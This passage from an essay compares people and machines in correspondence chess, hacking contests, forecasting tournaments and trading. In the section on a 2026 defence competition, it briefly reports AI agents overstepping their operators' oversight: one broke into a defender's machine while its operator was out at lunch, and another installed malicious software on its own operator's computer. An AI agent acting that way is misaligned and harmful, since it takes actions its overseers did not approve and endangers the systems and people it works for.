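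The sceptics in Uski's thread saw little in the 33rd final beyond engine play. Uski wrote that the draws were no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing, and guessed that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, had a machine running 256 threads. Another member, Uri Blass, said he would not be surprised if the only win came from somebody miscopying the engine's move, but he did not think that players simply copied Stockfish. A level position often has several moves that keep the draw, and a person can choose among them all game without affecting the result. In the sceptics' view, a player would do just as well to spend what his hours of analysis are worth on processors instead.

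Edwards supplies some evidence for this. He blamed the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from obtaining fast computers, and said his win over the reigning Russian champion in the Spanish Masters was partly due to the same shortage. This may be the win over Lobanov that his paper presents as a success of human preparation. But the paper dates that game to 2017, while *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, where he mentions the shortage, calls the tournament recent, so they may be different games. On the other hand, three Russians were among the ten players who shared the 33rd title, and none of them lost a game, so their computers, even if slower, were fast enough for a draw.

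### The missing experiment

A direct test would enter an engine with nobody allowed to intervene. The engine would have the same number of days as its opponents, computers at least as good as theirs, and extra computing power worth as much as the hours they spend on analysis. It would divide its time among its games by a fixed rule. Its opponents would be established correspondence players who didn't know which of their opponents were engines.

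With normal openings, draws would slow the test even more than in freestyle chess. If one side won all six decisive games, the result would be fairly convincing, since a sweep by either side would happen by chance only one time in 32. But if 98% of games are drawn, it would take about 300 games to get six decisive ones. The test should therefore start from unbalanced openings, much as Zipproth suggested for freestyle events, with each opening played twice so that each side gets the better position once.

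Nobody seems to have published such a match with current engines, but the ICCF has tried one part of it. In another forum thread, *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), members discuss a tournament that starts from preset openings like those used in TCEC, an engine championship. One entrant, Harvey Williamson, was glad to have a tournament with far fewer draws. The ICCF has also created a world championship in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, making most stored opening preparation useless. If the best players still won there, their advantage would have to come from something other than opening books.

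Every entrant in these events is a person with a computer, so a clear winner might simply have better hardware. The result would show that one combination was better than another, but not whether the person or the computer made the difference.

### Rutar's unequal draws

Another approach is to keep the normal openings and award different scores for different draws. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) wrote that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn, and announced a trial of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. A win earns five points and a loss none. If a game is drawn, a player who finishes with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. Each side gets two points if material is equal or the draw is agreed before move 31. The organisers intended the new scores as a tie-break.

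The test tournament began on the ICCF server on 15 November 2025, with 13 players, 78 games and $2,000 in prize money from Rutar. Ten players were correspondence grandmasters, and the field was stronger on paper than in the last three world championship finals. Nickel wanted to learn whether the system could separate tied players and how it would change play.

One reader objected under his article that the player with less material sometimes stands better, and predicted that players would stop sacrificing pieces and the draw rate would approach 100%. Another expected longer games, because players a pawn down in a drawn ending would play on to win it back. Rutar replied that the system increases the advantage of moving first, so an equal draw would be a success for Black, and White would have a reason to avoid lifeless openings. The grandmaster Karsten Müller called earlier tests promising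 and guessed that equal draws would be rarer than usual.

Rutar's scores could reveal small advantages that ordinary scoring hides. But they also change what players aim for, and programmers could adjust an engine to hold on to extra material in drawn positions. If the tournament produces a clear winner, the winner may have planned better than the other players or only tuned an engine better for the new rules. The games were due to take many months, and no final result seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

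## Hacking competitions open to people, AI agents and both

Unlike correspondence chess, some hacking competitions let machines enter on their own. The usual format is capture the flag, or CTF. The organisers write computer security puzzles, such as a program with a deliberate flaw or a message in a weak cipher, and hide a short string of text, the "flag", in each one. A team that finds the flag submits it for points. Harder puzzles earn more points, and ties usually go to the faster team. In the attack–defence format, each team protects its own computers while trying to break into its rivals'.

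The contest server immediately marks each flag right or wrong, so an AI agent can try many approaches without a person checking its answers. In most other fields, checking the machine's work is one of the main reasons to keep a person involved. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the security-testing firm Include Security, adds that contest programs are small and self-contained and that mistakes have minor consequences. In ordinary security work, a tester who strays outside the systems a client has agreed to can do serious harm, so a machine that wins these contests may still need supervision there.

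### DARPA's machine-only contests

In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest for machines alone, in which seven automated systems spent ten hours finding, attacking and repairing software flaws. According to Techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, a system called Mayhem pulled ahead in the tenth of 95 rounds and won clearly, although failures left it with no points in some later rounds. Mayhem then joined the human teams in the main contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and finished last. The winning human team came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Mayhem's makers were also based. The university lists further wins for its hackers in every year from 2022 to 2025.

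DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025. Seven finalists had built systems to find and patch flaws in the kind of open-source code that hospitals, power plants and water systems use, and the first prize was $4 million, according to DARPA (2025). The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Each task cost about $152 on average. The systems improved quickly, but the contest had no human teams, so its results can't show whether a person would have helped.

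### The mixed contests of 2025

Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, arranged two contests in 2025 in which AI agents competed with people. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes the first, which had about 150 human teams and six or seven AI teams (the article gives both numbers). The teams had 48 hours to solve 20 puzzles. Four of the AI agents each solved 19, and the best finished in the top 5%, though the best people worked just as fast. One AI team had spent about 500 hours building its system, while another had spent 17 hours adjusting existing tools.

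The second event had 62 puzzles and nearly 18,000 human players. Many puzzles required the agents to work with other machines over a network, but most of the agents had been built to work on a single computer. The best of the four agents solved 20 puzzles and came 859th. That put it in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones. The ranking among active teams is more meaningful, because about half the teams seem to have taken no active part.

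In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and runs contests, held a larger comparison called NeuroGrid. Over 72 hours, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* calculates the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and reports an average of 3.2. Much of this lead came from teams that solved nothing, which made up more than half of the human teams and about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

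The lead also shrank to 1.69 when the company compared the top 5% of each group, though that included only six of the 120 AI teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges were not solved by any AI team. However, there were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, so the best human team was more likely to be exceptional.

The top AI teams were about four times faster than the top human teams. The average speeds across all teams are less certain. According to Hack The Box's report, the AI teams were 43% faster, but according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), a news report on the same data, they were slightly slower.

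Hack The Box describes its AI teams as having people "in the loop", although entrants knew the event as an AI-only contest. 0ca, whose agent came fifth, called it autonomous and reported solving nothing by hand (*Neurogrid CTF*, 2025). But 0ca launched each run, watched for the agent to stop, and encouraged it to try new approaches when it did. Choosing to try a puzzle again is a small decision, but 0ca made it during the contest, so the entrant was not quite machine-only. NeuroGrid mostly compared people without AI against people supervising AI, so it can't show whether the supervision improved the AI teams' results.

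### Students and agents on the same new problems

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a live campus contest, comes closer to answering that question. The researchers recruited 41 of the 95 people who competed in the 24-hour event, which had 17 new challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, for a total of 7,700. The volunteers could use a chat assistant that ran on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers also gave the same challenges to 12 autonomous configurations, which paired each of four agent programs with each of the three models. Since the volunteers had access to the same models, the study compares machines alone with human–machine teams.

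Before the contest, 80% of the volunteers expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, and 61% expected to refine answers with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". Tang and colleagues report that teams gave the assistant larger subtasks as the competition went on.

Most volunteers had also said they preferred to understand a command before running it. Yet users took a median of 23 seconds to send back the result of a command or code the assistant suggested, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reviewing them. The puzzles' creator, who read some of the logs, thought these users were little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. They could refuse any step but seem to have exercised little real oversight.

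Results depended heavily on experience. Volunteers with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of the tasks they attempted with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Among volunteers who knew little about security, 64% of those used to working with AI reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those without that experience solved one challenge or none. The highest scorers had experience of both security and AI. They told the assistant what they suspected about a challenge and passed on details it could not see, while weaker players often asked it to solve the same challenge again and again.

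One beginner with no security knowledge finished second among the players at that level by asking the assistant to explain things. The players were volunteers who rated their own experience, and some individual scores may include teammates' work. Two of the three people with solid security knowledge but little AI experience solved at most one challenge, but three people are too few to say much about experts who are new to these tools.

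The best autonomous configuration solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. The next two configurations, with 4,600 and 4,300 points, would have come third and fifth. But the agent program behind the top score got only 1,100 points with the weakest model, and another program got 300 with that model. Machine-only entrants therefore ranged from near the top of the table to near the bottom on identical problems.

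Second place also slightly overstates the machine's ability. It was the best result from 12 configurations, each of which had up to three attempts at every challenge, with a bigger budget each time. The competition was a university event, and few of its puzzles were nearly as hard as those in an elite final. Still, the human teams had 24 hours and the same models, and most of them scored lower than the machine working alone.

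The researchers then asked the leading agent's developers to guide it by hand through the five challenges it had failed. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place. The added 800 points can only have come from one 300-point and one 500-point challenge, so the guidance helped only with easier challenges. In one case the agent had used up its budget trying to open a program on a computer with no display. A person told it to stop and examine the program another way, and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked.

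This resembles one of Meehl's broken-leg cases. But the developers knew their tool very well, and they worked after the contest on puzzles they knew it had failed. A fair comparison would give the agent, working alone, the same extra time and money.

### When everybody solves everything

Teams in Hack The Box's bigger annual contest now solve challenges faster. The median solve came 26 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. AI may explain some of this, but the number and mix of challenges also changed, as did the entrants, their preparation and their other tools.

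Seventeen of the top 25 teams in 2026 had registered an AI agent. Hack The Box says its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better" (ITPro, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026). The strongest teams may have been the first to adopt AI. The registered agents submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but that count presumably leaves out flags that players found with private help from an AI system. Hack The Box sells training to skilled people, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they matter more as agents improve, although its data on the best human team supports that conclusion.

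BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest with easy to medium puzzles, changed more abruptly. In 2025 only the winner came close to solving everything. In 2026 sixteen teams did, and at least 25 teams solved each puzzle. Include Security's writer, who played in both years, reports that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving and that most puzzles were solved within minutes of release. He came fifth on his own in 2025 and estimates that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI.

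With so many teams tied on points, speed decided the rankings, and human involvement slowed teams down. The writer ran an agent on each puzzle, switched between them and occasionally steered one in a better direction. This solved nearly everything but was "far from enough" for the top ten. The winning team ran several models on each puzzle at once, with another model coordinating them. If an agent seemed stuck, the coordinator restarted it with useful findings from the others. At NeuroGrid, 0ca had done a similar job by hand. In chess, too, programs have taken over choosing between engines.

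The automation may not have been complete. The writer says the agents could solve every puzzle except a few that involved searching public information. The leading teams solved those as well, so either a person helped or their agents were better than the ones he had seen.

### Defence contests and the hardest finals

Agents have done less well in contests that involve more than collecting flags. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, students defend a computer network while professionals attack it. In April 2026 ten student teams, each the winner of a regional contest, faced a team of Anthropic's AI agents. The agents came seventh of 11, and Dakota State University won, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Each student team had eight members, while Anthropic used as many as 32 agents,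 with little help from its employees.

The placing is only a rough comparison because two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while others attacked the students. Those two also relied heavily on AI agents. One of their agents found a password and broke into a defender's machine while its operator was out buying lunch. Another attacker's agent installed malicious software on his own computer, apparently to learn what it did. The attackers watched their agents closely for such mistakes.

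An all-AI team had already competed at regional level in March. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (Qweary, 2026), written by one of the attackers, describes 30 to 40 Claude agents defending the same systems and receiving the same extra tasks as the students. Agents have found defence harder, perhaps partly because defenders don't get an instant signal of success, such as a flag, but one national result is too little to establish that.

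Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, let an autonomous "AI Hacker" into its final in July 2026 as a special guest. KAIST, a Korean university, had developed it with the organisers, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). Twenty teams had qualified for the general division (박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). The AI Hacker was seventh at one point on the first day (김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*) and finished 18th.

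*해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that the AI Hacker finished 18th and that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won. The AI Hacker therefore seems to have lost to people who were also using AI, so its result is weak evidence of how it would have done against people without AI. It was also only one system, built at a university, and a better-funded one might have placed higher.

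DEF CON's main contest in August 2026 had no separate comparison of this kind, and its final, like correspondence chess, ranked only combinations of people and machines. The organisers penalised solving by AI alone in the online qualifier but allowed unlimited use of AI in the attack–defence final, according to *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* (이). Twelve of the 686 teams in the qualifier reached the final, where two Korean teams came second and third. *RaonSecure Co., Ltd.'s White Hat Hacker Advances to the Finals* (An, 2026), a report based on a company announcement, credits RaonSecure's finalists with combining AI and their own expertise.

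A car-hacking side contest at DEF CON is a clearer example of people directing AI agents. The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) says its researchers ran several agents at once, reviewed the agents' findings and decided what to do next. The team beat 83 teams and solved every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours. This is the company's own account, and the company does not say how an agent working alone would have done.

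The table sets out how much people did during each contest, leaving aside the work of building the systems.

| Entrant | People's part during the contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem, 2016 | None | First of 7 machines, then last against human teams |
| Best agent in the campus study | None | 4,900 points, level with second place |
| Same agent, guided afterwards | Hints and small repairs | 5,700 points, enough for first |
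| AI teams at NeuroGrid, 2025 | Supervision, and sometimes encouragement to continue | Best solved 32 of 36 |
| Top ten at BSidesSF, 2026 | Apparently little or none in solving | All puzzles solved |
| Anthropic's defence team, 2026 | "Little help" from employees | 7th of 11 |
| AI Hacker at Codegate, 2026 | None reported | 18th |
| AUTOCRYPT, 2026 | Reviewed findings and chose each next step | First |

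*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) divides entries to CSAW, a student hacking contest, into those steered by a person, those an agent completes autonomously, and hybrids. In 2025, autonomous and hybrid entries completed more of the puzzles that required repeated testing and the use of tools than those steered by a person. But teams chose their own method, and the organisers gave bonus credit for autonomous systems, so the better teams may have been more likely to choose automation.

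### Do these contests still measure people?

*The CTF scene is dead*, a May 2026 essay by a player from an internationally ranked team, argues that open online contests no longer measure human skill. By late 2025, according to the essay, a team could start an agent on every puzzle, wait an hour and work only on whatever was left. A high place then depended on how well a team had automated its work and how much computing it could afford, sometimes more than on security skill. Some strong teams now play less or not at all. The experience of Include Security's writer at BSidesSF is good evidence that rankings can change for reasons other than skill, because his estimated fall from fifth to 75th had nothing to do with his own ability.

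Defenders of the contests reply that the hardest finals still need people. Include Security reports that agents without human help could not solve most of the puzzles at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite contest. Many contests award more points for puzzles that few teams solve, so the ones AI can't solve decide the winner. Organisers can also design challenges to be hard for AI. At an on-site final in Singapore in April 2026, fifty people had six hours for five challenges. Some of the organisers told uzyn (2026, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*) that they had worked hard to keep language models from solving them easily.

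This defence is weaker than it sounds. Include Security's evidence on DEF CON dates from August 2025, which its writer called a long time ago in AI. By December, agents could apparently solve some of hxp's cryptography puzzles alone. Puzzles that keep agents out can also be unpleasant for people, because they often depend on guesswork or poorly documented software.

The essay answers that a few elite finals can't save the format most people play. Teams usually reach such finals through easier qualifiers, so if agents can win the qualifiers, fewer people with the necessary skill will get to the hard puzzles. Beginners also lose a visible way to improve. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, from a security firm that wants to keep the contests going, similarly complains that learners' progress now takes much longer to show on the leaderboard. It adds that puzzle authors get no useful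 feedback when players have a language model do the solving. If so, the contests have a version of Bainbridge's problem, because the easy puzzles that agents now solve used to prepare people for the hard ones.

Both sides could be right. A hard final may show that a team with skilled members beats one that relies on agents alone, but it doesn't show how skilled those members are, since another team might make up for weaker skills by buying more computing power. The campus study suggests that the scores still reflect some human ability, but much of it is the ability to direct an AI system.

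Organisers who want to measure human skill alone can ban AI, as the Swiss university EPFL did for the on-site final of its LakeCTF. According to the essay, such bans are almost impossible to enforce online. DEF CON's penalty for AI-only solving is also hard to enforce, because a flag looks the same whether a person or an AI found it. CSAW entrants must submit their conversations with the AI or a record of the agent's actions along with the flag, and a correct flag earns nothing if this evidence doesn't show how they reached it.

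## Forecasting tournaments with people, bots and combinations

Entrants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for events whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Unlike solutions in a hacking contest, these forecasts can earn partial credit and be averaged. Organisers can combine the forecasts of people and machines with simple arithmetic, so a person can improve the result without overriding the machine's forecast.

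### Brier scores and the gain from averaging

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible score.

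Suppose a machine and a person forecast two events, and both events happen:

| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Person | 50% | 80% | 0.145 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 65% | 0.106 |

The person is less accurate than the machine, yet the average beats both of them. The general rule for two forecasters is:

Score of the average = mean of the two scores − ¼ × mean squared difference between the forecasts

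The average beats the better forecaster whenever the gap between their scores is less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts. A partner who makes the same errors as the machine therefore adds little. For example, a second program that gives 88% and 48% scores 0.142, slightly better than the person, but averaging the two programs gives 0.136, worse than the first program alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about language models: a weaker forecaster with different errors can be worth more than a stronger one that repeats the others' forecasts. Leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, according to work cited in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), so people could help if they make different mistakes.

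To improve on a machine by overriding it, a person has to know when it is wrong. Averaging human and machine forecasts removes that requirement, but somebody must still decide how much weight each forecaster gets, and a bad enough forecaster makes the average less accurate.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested combinations of people and machines before language models were good enough to forecast. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and oil prices. The researchers' system, SAGE, randomly assigned 547 paid volunteers to three groups, while a separate team ran a control group on another platform.

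| Group | People | Help they received |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or machine forecasts |
| Data | 190 | News articles and charts of past figures |
| Models | 158 | The same, plus a statistical model's forecast |
| Interactive | 199 | The same, plus the ability to adjust the model |

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. SAGE then pooled the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to those from people with good track records. On questions with a clear series of past data, a machine forecast counted as much as the forecasts of eight average people.

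The best SAGE combination had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.3398 for the best combination of the control group's forecasts. This is the 10% improvement that IARPA claims for the programme on its *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page. However, most of the gain came from SAGE's pooling method and its additional volunteers. The researchers estimated that the pooling method, applied to the control group alone, would have produced 31% of the gain. Adding the SAGE volunteers' forecasts raised this to 97%, and including machine forecasts in the pool supplied the rest. The best SAGE combination also included the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people.

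The machines may have contributed more than the last 3%, because some volunteers had seen the machines' forecasts. On questions where the strongest model was available, pooled forecasts from groups that saw model forecasts were about 6% better than those from groups that didn't. Adding the model to the pool improved the forecasts by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. Access to the model helped skilled individual forecasters but not average ones.

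The trial also showed why combining could work. On 153 questions, two simple statistical models beat the average human forecast but did slightly worse than the best pool of people who hadn't seen the models. The correlation between the better model's scores and the human pool's was only 0.3, so the model and the pool tended to do badly on different questions.

Five years later, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with a language model to talk to. Those with either of two strong assistants were 24–28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model offered no forecasts. The researchers had told one of the strong assistants to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before, but it still helped. When one unusual question was excluded, the advantage rose to 29% for this assistant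 and 41% for the other. The trial did not measure how much people improve a machine's forecasts.

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for bots since 2024 and compares the best bots with professional forecasters it selects, called Pros. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions between January and April, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It then grouped the ten leading bots into one team and the Pros into another, and combined the forecasts within each team.

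The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is too close to say which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03. These scores use logarithms instead of squared errors. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, and −1.25 means nearly 99%. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

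Individually, the Pros were still ahead, taking nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked everyone by total score on the shared questions. A bot called GreeneiBot2 came tenth. In February, Metaculus (2026) had published a projection that AI could pass its Pros by mid-2027. The spring result suggests that well-built bots, which add their own research and pool several models, may do so sooner.

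### The first Cup won by an AI

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest for people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won one of its seasonal editions for the first time. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. Neither article gives the winning margin. Neither says whether Liang reviewed or changed any of the bot's forecasts, so it is uncertain whether the entry was strictly machine-only.

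The win followed a strong spring, when an AI from the startup Preseen finished third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a human forecaster who works with Preseen, nevertheless calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Cup gives most points to entrants who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours anybody who answers every question and updates often. In the summer 2025 Cup, only 51 of 551 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th overall that season, but it was also 37th among those 51. Part of a bot's advantage in the Cup is that it can keep answering and updating, though an employer choosing between a bot and a person would value that too.

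### ForecastBench and its two-year-old human scores

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that AI would reach parity in November 2026.

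The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions in August and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The institute's own test of overall accuracy gave Cassi a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with Cassi's system and the superforecasters being equally accurate, though they don't prove it.

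The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and that they did little of either here. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

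The tournaments also leave out some questions on which people may be stronger. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The Cup has a four-month horizon, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years.

### Do people still improve the average?

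Whether human involvement survives competition with machines depends on which people are involved. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They measured accuracy by the correlation between each predicted ranking and the real one. The best person reached 0.45 and the best model 0.74. Neither pooled forecasts nor combinations of people and models did better than the best model alone.

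Some of the best model's lead may be luck, because there were only 30 projects and the researchers identified that model as the best only after seeing the results. Still, the averaging rule predicts this outcome when one set of forecasts is much less accurate than the other. The managers were not practised forecasters, and they had only the same information as the models.

Metaculus's Pros are a much better match for the machines. Metaculus's spring analysis doesn't combine the two teams' forecasts, but its published figures allow a rough estimate of how a combination would have scored, if every question is treated as yes-or-no. The width of the confidence interval implies that the teams typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. If they were equally accurate overall, differences of that size would make a simple average of their probabilities about 0.4 points better than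 either team. With the measured gap of 1.25 points, the average would have finished about one point ahead of the bots and roughly level with the Pros. Adding the Pros would probably have helped the bots, but 99 questions are too few to confirm such a small gain.

Combining bots helped, but the teams still scored below the Pros. The leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, performance began to fall as weaker bots were added.

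A prediction market is a harder human crowd to beat, because its traders respond to news and to one another. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that an average of language models had about twice the market's Brier score. Specialised systems do better, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested one on 1,610 market questions. The system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting firm, casts more doubt on what general-purpose models contribute.

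### When the bot reads the crowd

Many supposedly machine-only forecasts already contain human judgment. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus compared the benchmark's baseline models with and without this price. They scored 51.5 on the index without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed good evidence of beating it, and that evidence disappears after correcting for the number of entries tested.

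The superforecasters also saw the price, so comparing them with the AI systems is fair in that respect. But the comparison measures how well each improves on a crowd, not how well a machine would forecast without one. A forecast close to the price also does not prove copying, since a good independent forecast would often be close to it too.

Good Judgment describes a test by the Financial Times in which an AI system matched the market in forecasting decisions by the US central bank. The system cited market trackers as a main source in its explanations. The published description mentions no person approving or changing its forecasts, so by the usual definition it was a machine-only entrant, but it depended on traders who had bet money on their opinions. Metaculus keeps bots from copying the Pros' answers by hiding them, although a bot with web access might find market prices for similar questions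 elsewhere.

People and bots draw on each other's forecasts. Top human forecasters use AI for research, and one at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional who helps him improve his predictions. Bots also trade on the markets whose prices other bots use. AI's lower cost will probably increase its use. A superforecaster team can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon. If he is right, a bot that consults the market price will mostly be using other bots' forecasts.

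## Financial trading: from human traders to human limits

Prediction markets are small compared with the markets for shares and futures, where programs took over most of the trading long before language models could forecast. Trading firms compete for profit, though not in an organised contest, so if competitive pressure removes people from decisions anywhere, it should do so in these markets.

### From the floor to the program

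When trading took place on exchange floors, a customer phoned a broker, who walked to the share's trading post and haggled with other brokers or with a specialist, a dealer responsible for keeping trade in that share orderly. Exchanges then moved to electronic order books, in which a computer matches offers to buy and sell by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. People typed in the orders at first and later wrote programs to send them.

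People still handled the large majority of transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Goldman Sachs bought Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, a leading specialist firm, for $5.4 billion in 2000, and in 2014 it was asking $30 million for the firm's floor-trading unit (Los Angeles Times, 2014). The Chicago exchange group CME closed its futures pits in 2015, except the one for the S&P 500 index (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016). Trading became much cheaper over these decades, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second.

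The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the American regulator of share trading, describes how one large firm handled a customer's order in 2012. The customer's broker sent the order to Knight, whose system recorded it as a "parent" order. A program called SMARS then split it into smaller "child" orders and sent them to whichever exchanges seemed likely to fill them. The customer had chosen the share and the amount. Engineers at Knight had written the rules for splitting orders, and managers had set limits on some of the risks. People were also responsible for stopping the program if it went wrong.

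No single figure gives the share of trading that is automated, partly because some trades combine a human decision with automated execution, as when a fund manager decides to buy and lets an algorithm place the orders. The good figures each cover only part of trading. Knight handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. In London in 2015, races between programs made up 22% of trading volume in the hundred largest companies. People have kept a larger role in the auctions that set closing prices on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where floor brokers still entered 35% of orders by hand in 2019.

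### The race for a stale price

Suppose a trading firm is offering shares in a London company at £10.00 when S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago. Every fast firm's program calculates that the shares are now worth £10.03, so the offer is out of date, or "stale". The offering firm sends a message to cancel it, while its rivals send messages to buy at £10.00. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so if a rival's message comes first, the rival gains three pence a share at the offering firm's expense.

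Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim analysed it in 2015. All the firms learn the same news at the same moment, but one can still profit because the exchange treats time as continuous and the firm whose message is processed first takes the whole profit. In older theories of markets, a trader profits by knowing something that others don't. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them made the offer, the other nine try to snipe it, and its cancellation comes first only one time in ten. The firm has to cover these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which other investors pay.

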